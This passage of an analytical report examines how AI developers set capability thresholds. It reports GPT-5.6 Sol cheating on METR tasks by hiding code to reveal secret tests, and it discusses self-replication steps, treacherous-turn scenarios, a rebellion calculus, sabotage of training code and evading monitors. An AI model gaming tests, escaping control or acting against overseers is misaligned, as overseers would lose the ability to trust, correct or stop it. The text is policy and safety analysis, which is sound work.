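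In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached one before it had done so. On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for training and mentioned work on "a framework to codify these practices". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described precautions during research, internal use and release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 definitions are still the latest known.

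### Why companies avoid exact scores

Vague definitions would matter less if a company also named the tests that would show whether a model meets them. Anthropic says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It had already begun moving in this direction by October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required its staff to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new risks or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

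OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but the final decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The framework does not list the scores, so outsiders can see the loose definition but not the exact figures that prompt a closer look.

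Magic, a start-up that makes coding models, illustrates the case for looser wording than an exact figure. Its 2024 policy said it would adopt a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Within half a year, such a score was ordinary. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported about 66% for R1, a model whose weights anyone could download. LiveCodeBench also regularly gains new problems, so the same percentage need not represent the same ability a year later. The trigger was a sensible early reminder to start testing, but it could not have shown whether a model was able to make a weapon or attack a network.

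Elon Musk's company xAI used a different kind of score in its August 2025 framework, which limited models to answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This limit is easy to check and measures an important safeguard. But a developer can meet it by training the model to refuse questions like those in the test. The knowledge remains in the model, and a differently worded request might still draw it out. The score also provides little evidence of whether the answers would have helped anyone, which a capability threshold is meant to measure.

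OpenAI met a related problem with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not distinguish Astra from a stronger successor. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that the training data included material about the test, so it put together a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a score on ExploitBench, it would have had to rewrite the definition or keep using a test it no longer trusted. It could keep the written definition because that definition describes an ability and doesn't specify a test.

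Despite these difficulties, OpenAI has returned to the idea of a common score. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that the industry base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the probability p_i to each token that actually came next, the formula is:

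perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The quantity inside the brackets is the average loss that scaling laws describe, so this proposal shares much of the reasoning behind compute thresholds. But it measures the result of training instead of the compute used, so it would catch an efficient model that a count of FLOP misses.

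But perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Suppose two companies' models have the same total loss of 230 on a passage, but one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 120. The first model then has a perplexity of about 10 and the second about 6.8, although they predict the passage equally well. The companies could correct for this by agreeing on a test text and calculating the loss per character, but they would still have to keep the text out of everyone's training data.

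A more serious weakness is that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded this and the problem of comparison, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The article adds that the perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first threshold. Even if it did, a model's perplexity would not show whether the model could replace a missing laboratory expert, so the score could supplement the task-based definitions but not substitute for them.

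The defence of loose wording therefore holds for tests, because a company should be free to replace a test that models have outgrown or that their developers have trained them to pass. It is weaker for words such as "many" and "significantly", because a developer could say how many systems, or how large an increase in the chance of success, without naming a benchmark. Anthropic does something like this in its footnotes, where it puts the number of specialists in the hundreds. It also acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks that outside bodies should eventually decide whether a developer's argument is adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make that decision.

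## The view that general autonomy should mark the line

Some people would base the threshold on general autonomy, a model's ability to do long and varied work unaided, because a list of dangerous tasks leaves out threats that nobody has foreseen. A model that can work alone on a software project for several days has to plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them. The same skills would help it carry out other long projects, including harmful ones that nobody thought to list.

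AI research gets special attention because a model that is good at it can help build a stronger one, which may then have any of the abilities on the list. Anthropic says it tests research ability because it could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The company would use such a model internally before customers saw it, so precautions would have to start before release. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop their own successors. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers this one of three possible futures. Anthropic sees itself on a milder path, where people still set the direction but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more.

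### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR grades tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

METR first collects software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. It then hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and checks the results for cheating.

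Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to this decline. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply p falls as t increases. H is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals H.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, H was about 12 hours, and a k of 0.6 roughly reproduces the published curve. An 80% chance of success requires (t/H)^k to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is:

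t = 12 hours / 4^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours

The model therefore had an even chance on a 12-hour task, but an 80% chance only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times come to each task like a new employee, and someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

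### The latest values and their limits

In METR's first series, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. Models of InstructGPT's generation, which fall within that period, could manage only tasks measured in seconds. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). On that suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours and 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. By May, it was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

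In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update as evidence about models' ability to speed up AI research. The main result, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information, is that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

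These figures are much less exact than a count of FLOP. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over 12. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take a person eight hours or more. The figures also depend on the choice of tasks. Replacing the old suite with the new one cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may not reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty for the models barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold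 increases.

Cheating can change the result more than any of this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

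METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. If a rule had required stricter precautions at, say, a 24-hour horizon, whether it applied would have depended on how METR scored the cheating.

### Why the success rate matters

The 50% and 80% horizons suit different decisions. Someone who wants to break into a computer system may need to succeed only once and be able to retry easily. With a 50% chance on each of four independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. A precaution against misuse should therefore start no later than the 50% horizon suggests. But a company that wants to leave a model in charge of a project needs it to get a series of steps right. A model with an 80% chance at each of five steps completes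 all five about 33% of the time, and one with a 50% chance does so about 3% of the time. Even the 80% horizon therefore overstates a model's ability to replace a researcher.

Retries help less than the first calculation suggests, because attempts at the same task are not independent. METR found that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries could help only with the mixed group, so they might raise the share of tasks it eventually completed to about two-thirds, but not to 94%.

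### The companies' thresholds for automated research

The three leading companies define their research thresholds by whether a model could replace researchers or has sped up progress, rather than by a time horizon. Google DeepMind's entries in the table come from the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Company | What the model can do | How fast AI progress has become |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation |
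| OpenAI | High: help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Critical: one generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than the historical rate because of the model's use |

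Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these equal a ninefold increase in compute, which Anthropic calls the "effective scaleup". Each year's gain multiplies the last, so two normal years produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. A company that achieves an 81-fold increase in one year has therefore doubled its rate of progress.

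If compute only triples in that year, better algorithms have to provide the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. So automation that speeds up algorithmic research but not the supply of chips has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double progress overall. Anthropic also notes that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

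On speed alone, a company would reach Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's Critical level. In Anthropic's example, progress at five times the normal rate would mean an effective increase of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. OpenAI says that at Critical it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic does not commit to a halt at its threshold, but it plans ambitious security research, thorough logging of its internal AI development and reports reviewed by an outside expert.

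### How near the companies say they are

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The same month, OpenAI said it had achieved an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. That milestone is not one of the levels in OpenAI's framework.

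Both companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier self-assessment, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its criticisms included the small sample and framing of a staff survey. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

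METR then spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a speed-up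 for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She may be right, but the published numbers are inconclusive. The interval for the benchmark scores includes values well below two. Anthropic's policy also compares the current rate with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Naam described Anthropic in November as expecting to reach the threshold soon.

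OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimated from late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also said that most of the core ideas behind its latest Astra models had come from people.

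### Self-replication

A more specific proposal would require strict precautions once a model could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there. The developer could no longer monitor such a copy or switch it off. To do this, the model would have to obtain its own weights, earn or steal money, rent computers, install itself and survive attempts to shut it down.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested many of these steps separately in controlled settings. Models have improved quickly, and by 2025 the best could do many of the simpler steps, such as setting up a model on rented computers. They had more trouble passing realistic identity checks and keeping copies running for long periods. Success at separate steps does not show that a model would attempt the whole sequence, or that it could complete it while people tried to stop it.

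OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked self-replication as part of a broad category called "model autonomy". In 2025, OpenAI split that category into three and kept thresholds only for self-improvement. It made replication and long-range autonomy research categories because it thought their threat models were not yet mature enough. This was a fair criticism of self-replication as a threshold, since a copy running on a rented server harms nobody until it does something else, such as attacking a network. The argument for a separate threshold is that once a model has copied itself outside the developer's control, the developer can't correct it, whatever it does next. A developer that waits for the model to also gain a harmful ability, such as hacking, may therefore be unable to apply any precautions.

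### Which horizon corresponds to which harm?

Nobody has shown that a two-day or two-week horizon makes a particular disaster possible. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a week-long horizon is weak evidence about whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The horizon also doesn't measure many of the things that determine harm, such as what the model has access to and who is using it.

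Supporters can reply that a short horizon is useful evidence of safety, even if a long one doesn't prove danger. If a harmful project takes skilled people months and a model usually fails at tasks that take them a few hours, the model is unlikely to complete the project alone. METR reasoned in roughly this way in 2025 about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged that the model posed little risk from automated research or from replicating outside human control. It also considered how the model had changed from its predecessor, which it had already judged unlikely to pose these risks. The argument weakens as horizons approach a working week, because they then need to double only a few more times to reach the length of the harmful projects. It also doesn't apply to a model that helps a person with one hard step, as in the biological threat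 models.

### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR says that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and its researchers found that models did worse on messier ones. Company data suggests that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. According to Naam, models reach 80% success on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

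The models seem weakest at judgment. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. They have no such check for choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

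One reply is that the gap delays the danger without removing it. Even a hundredfold gap would close in about seven doublings, or roughly two years at 3.6 months each. Naam answers that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Still, in *OpenAI's Research acceleration*, the company estimates that its agents' success on real tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

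The tidiness of METR's tasks matters less for some dangers than for others. An attacker can check whether an attack on a computer worked, so benchmark horizons may be a reasonable guide to hacking ability. They are a poor guide to whether a model could run a research programme, the ability that the companies' research thresholds concern.

### Seeing acceleration in time

A company can measure a rate of progress only after some progress has happened. METR's comparison covered about a year of models since October 2025, and the result was still compatible with anything from a modest acceleration to nearly a tripling. Forecasts had not made up for the lack of measurements. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown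 University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

The companies have partly allowed for this. Anthropic's threshold applies if the company expects a doubling, even before observing one, and OpenAI's Critical level includes the research ability that would come before the acceleration. OpenAI intends its High level as an earlier warning, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter precautions.

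Thresholds that trigger earlier would need better data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight keeps pace. CSET found that the evidence depended almost entirely on patchy voluntary releases, and OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Publishing such figures regularly could reveal automation while its effect on progress was still small. Someone would still have to decide which precaution each figure should trigger, and no one has yet done that for the time horizon either.

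## The view that the ability to act against overseers should mark the line

Some researchers would require stricter precautions once a model could pursue its own aims and succeed even if its overseers tried to stop it. They worry about misalignment, in which a model pursues objectives its developers did not intend. On this view, a weak misaligned model is harmless because its overseers would notice what it was doing and could switch it off or retrain it. These researchers care less about how long a model can work unaided, because a model that can do a week's work alone may still stop when told to.

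### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined how developers might pass this point without noticing. In his scenario, driverless lorries crash and military drones fire on civilians because the AI controlling them judges badly. Engineers build smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it should be unable to do damage. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and disaster follows. Bostrom described this reversal as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and called it the treacherous turn.

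An AI can turn against its overseers without any change in its aims. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak agent may do better by cooperating and trading with people than by fighting them, and that its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. An agent that can resist them and take what it wants by force no longer has these reasons to cooperate.

The AI also doesn't have to deceive anyone beforehand. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, so the sponsor likes it more as it becomes more capable. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. The earlier version had no hidden plan for tests to find.

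Good behaviour in tests can't settle whether a model is safe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer thinks a new model has a 90% chance of being safe, a 5% chance of being visibly unsafe and a 5% chance of being unsafe but behaving well whenever anyone tests it. Perfect tests of behaviour would rule out only the visibly unsafe case. If the model passed, the chance that it was safe would be 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95%, and repeating the tests would not raise it. To become more confident, the developer would need another kind of evidence, such as evidence that the model would fail if it tried to do harm.

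### Carlsmith's three features

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) described the abilities such a model would need. He focused on systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system doesn't have to match people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to do the tasks with almost no human help. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not qualify, since winning at chess brings little power.

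Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go, does this when it chooses moves by looking ahead to their consequences, but a thermostat does not. Carlsmith thought that some self-driving cars probably qualified, but he left the question open for systems like GPT-3, because it may not be possible to tell from their outputs whether they are planning. To qualify, a system would have to choose its outputs because they advanced an objective, so writing an excellent business plan on request would not be enough.

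A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world is accurate enough to show what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings. As a rough guide, such a planner could predict the consequences of resisting a shutdown as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

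The combination is dangerous because power helps with almost any objective. A system that needs money, computers or more time to finish its task has a reason to acquire them, and to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it those aims. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasted a power-seeking system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He thought other AI failures would be easier to contain, because a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows and won't resist when people step in.

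### When an attempt would make sense

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that AI agents already met many of the conditions on planning and motivation, so he focused more on whether rebellion would be rational from the AI's point of view. He compared the AI's choice to that of an employee deciding whether to hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how content she is with her job, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed and how bad it would be to get caught.

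One can write the comparison as an inequality. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of the power gained, C the model's aversion to what it must do to gain it, F the cost of failure and S the value of carrying on as normal. Rebellion is the better option if:

p(V − C) − (1 − p)F > S

With invented values of V = 100, C = 20, F = 30 and S = 10, the model would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded about 36%. If its overseers made failure twice as bad for it, raising F to 60, it would need a chance above 50%. Training that raised its aversion to deceit and theft from 20 to 50 would have the same effect. Carlsmith calls the first measure option control and the second motivation control, and thinks researchers have given too little attention to combining them. Better monitoring would also help by lowering p.

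So the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous depends partly on its overseers. A model that could sabotage a careless company might have no realistic chance of sabotaging a careful one, so a single score could not serve as the threshold for both. Overseers matter less when a model is extremely capable. If an AI could take over the world easily and in many ways, p would be close to one, the consequences of failure would hardly affect its decision, and it could choose the route it disliked least.

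This reasoning assumes that the model judges its chances fairly well, as Carlsmith acknowledged in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. An overconfident model might rebel too early and fail, which could at least warn its overseers. A threshold set at the point where success becomes likely would come too late to prevent that attempt.

### Three reasons why the risk grows

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates three effects that people often combine when they say that more capable models are more dangerous.

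Bad aims become more likely as models become more capable. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down is more likely to end up working against its developers without the developers noticing or training this out. Redwood Research also expects future gains in ability to come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

People also give more capable models more to do. They now keep most models away from high-stakes work and check their outputs, largely because the models aren't good enough to be worth using more freely. As models improve, companies will probably run them in large numbers with wide permissions and little supervision, because doing so is productive.

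The remaining reason is that a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries to cause harm. Redwood Research divides this into three further tasks. The model might quietly weaken computer security or sabotage safety research while doing its assigned work. It might escape the company's control, which is harder if the company has prepared for an attempt. After escaping, it would still have to outcompete humanity to take over the world, which would be difficult even if the company had been completely reckless.

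Because these effects combine, Redwood Research expects the risk to rise quickly around the time when AI can replace a large share of human mental work. For companies that make no special effort against hidden misalignment, it roughly estimates that the harm from models that triple the speed of AI research and development would be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for models that speed up the work tenfold, and 25% for models just capable of automating it fully. METR's estimate of roughly a doubling at Anthropic would be below the threefold speedup, if the two measures of speed are comparable.

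Redwood Research calls these guesses very uncertain, but they suggest that the choice of threshold matters. Redwood expects serious misalignment to become plausible, meaning more than 5% likely, well before the overall risk reaches 5%. A company that started expensive precautions as soon as bad aims were plausible might start years before the model could do much to pursue them. If it waited until the model could succeed, it would have a stronger case for the expense but less time to prepare.

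### Anthropic's threshold covers use as well as ability

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed work and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, which could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence of their successors' safety.

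This threshold requires only moderate ability, far below Carlsmith's standard of outperforming the best humans. It also depends on how much a company relies on the model and how much access the model has. If two companies have identical copies of a model, and one uses it to draft advertisements while the other lets it edit the training code for the next model and write the safety tests, only the second is likely to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy accordingly titles the column "Capability or usage threshold".

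A company could therefore cross the line within hours by changing a model's permissions, without any new training. A test before release would miss such a change. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater misalignment risks than any it has publicly analysed. Outsiders still have to trust the company to notice, since they can't see what its models have access to.

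A usage threshold has an advantage before training begins, because the developer can already decide what the model will be allowed to access but can only forecast what it will be able to do. Sticking to that decision is hard once the model turns out to be useful.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may rest mostly on the models being too weak to do so. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would add access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that their models do not tend to deceive or sabotage users. Anthropic promises to report on its own models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It expects to meet the standard it recommends for all leading developers but does not guarantee that it will, partly because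 models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. The September version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), described two levels of "instrumental reasoning". Both depended on situational awareness (the ability to work out and use relevant details of the model's deployment) and stealth (the ability to get around oversight).

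Under Google DeepMind's approach, a model reached Level 1 if it could get around basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, the company could not rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company suggested using an automated monitor to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it planned to do so. A model reached Level 2 if even this monitoring could not detect or rule out the risk. Google DeepMind had no precaution ready for Level 2 and was still researching one. It called the whole approach "illustrative only" and did not define what would make the risk acceptable at either level.

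The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* made the scheme more definite. It replaced the two levels with a single "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, whose definition closely follows the old Level 1. When a model reaches this level, the company periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. It adds safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. Development can continue in the meantime, so the level does not limit training.

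The new version has no counterpart to Level 2. A model that can defeat monitoring of its reasoning crosses the same line as one that can defeat only basic checks. Google DeepMind says misalignment risks may become severe at its thresholds for automated AI research, where it recommends stronger precautions. But a model might become very good at evading monitors before it could automate a research team. The company would then have to rely on its general assessments to distinguish that model from one that can defeat only basic checks.

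Google DeepMind may accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. This condition is also weak, because the level is defined partly by stealth, and a model that reaches it is better able to hide such tendencies. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version overall, but says it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

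### Features that come in degrees

Planning, awareness and stealth have no agreed unit of measurement like FLOP or hours of human work. Carlsmith conceded that his terms were imprecise, that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and that the power a skill brings changes with society and technology. He doubted that any capability threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger, and in choosing his own he erred on the side of including systems that might prove harmless. The words "moderate" and "extensive", which Anthropic uses to describe capacity and access, are as open to interpretation as "significantly" in its threshold for known weapons.

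Supporters can answer that a rough threshold is enough to clear some models. We can know that AlphaGo will not resist being switched off without measuring its strategic awareness precisely. Under Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out" wording, doubt is also a reason for precautions, as it was when OpenAI used the same phrase about Astra. But this answer helps least with the most capable models. Once they meet the conditions on planning and awareness, those conditions no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, and the developer has to rely on its estimate of whether an attempt to act against overseers would succeed.

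### Role-play and stable aims

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that some recent models have shown an ability to plot and deceive in test scenarios. A sceptic can reply that language models learn from human writing, which contains many scheming characters, and that a dramatic test may simply prompt the model to play one. The same model might be cooperative in the next conversation, and if it has no lasting aims, it has no reason to wait for a chance to act against its overseers.

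Carlsmith separates the ability to plan from behaviour that planning actually drives, and he requires the model to be coherent enough to carry out a plan instead of abandoning it for something else. In his 2021 report, a system's objectives need to last only as long as the plan does and don't have to stay the same in all circumstances.

The role-play objection is therefore strongest against a slow treacherous turn, in which a model would have to maintain the same deception through months of use and retraining. It is weaker against sabotage that takes an hour. If a model with access to a company's training code plays a saboteur and inserts a real flaw, the flaw remains after the role-play ends. Anthropic's wording allows for this because it refers to what a system could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently".

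More broadly, critics of Bostrom's story take the good behaviour of most models so far as evidence that training makes models genuinely helpful, since present models do not seem to be waiting for a chance to rebel. Defenders reply that models with little ability to pursue long-term plans could not have acted otherwise. Continued good behaviour from increasingly autonomous models should make people somewhat more optimistic, but Bostrom's story also predicts good behaviour until a model turns on its overseers. The two sides may therefore go on disagreeing until a model could succeed in rebelling, when waiting for more evidence would be most dangerous.

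### Harm without a hidden aim

A capable model can also do great damage by mistake. Google DeepMind has said that most of the events its agent monitors flag do not stem from adversarial intent. More often, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the agents misunderstood the task or were too eager to achieve the user's goal. This is useful evidence about which failures are common, but weaker evidence about the rarest and worst ones, because monitors can't flag deception they don't detect.

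The usual reply, which Carlsmith makes, is that people can correct an honest mistake because the system won't resist. This holds when an agent misreads a request and produces a bad report. It is less reassuring when an agent with administrator access deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, because the harm is done before anyone can intervene.

Improving the model may also affect the two dangers differently. In Bostrom's story, better judgement makes accidents rarer, while greater ability makes betrayal more likely to succeed. A threshold based only on the ability to defeat overseers would miss a clumsy model with too much access. Limiting access would help with both dangers, for example by preventing the model from deleting the backups, whether accidentally or deliberately.

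## The view that the limit should be set on harm, not on ability

Two groups of researchers would start from the harm a model could do rather than from its abilities. One would set a limit on the probability and severity of harm, as regulators do for aircraft and power stations, and use that limit to decide where capability thresholds belong. The other thinks nobody can say how dangerous a model is without knowing who will use it, with what access and against which defences. When an agent deletes a hospital's records, for example, the harm depends partly on who gave it administrator access and whether anyone kept a backup.

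### Limits on risk in other industries

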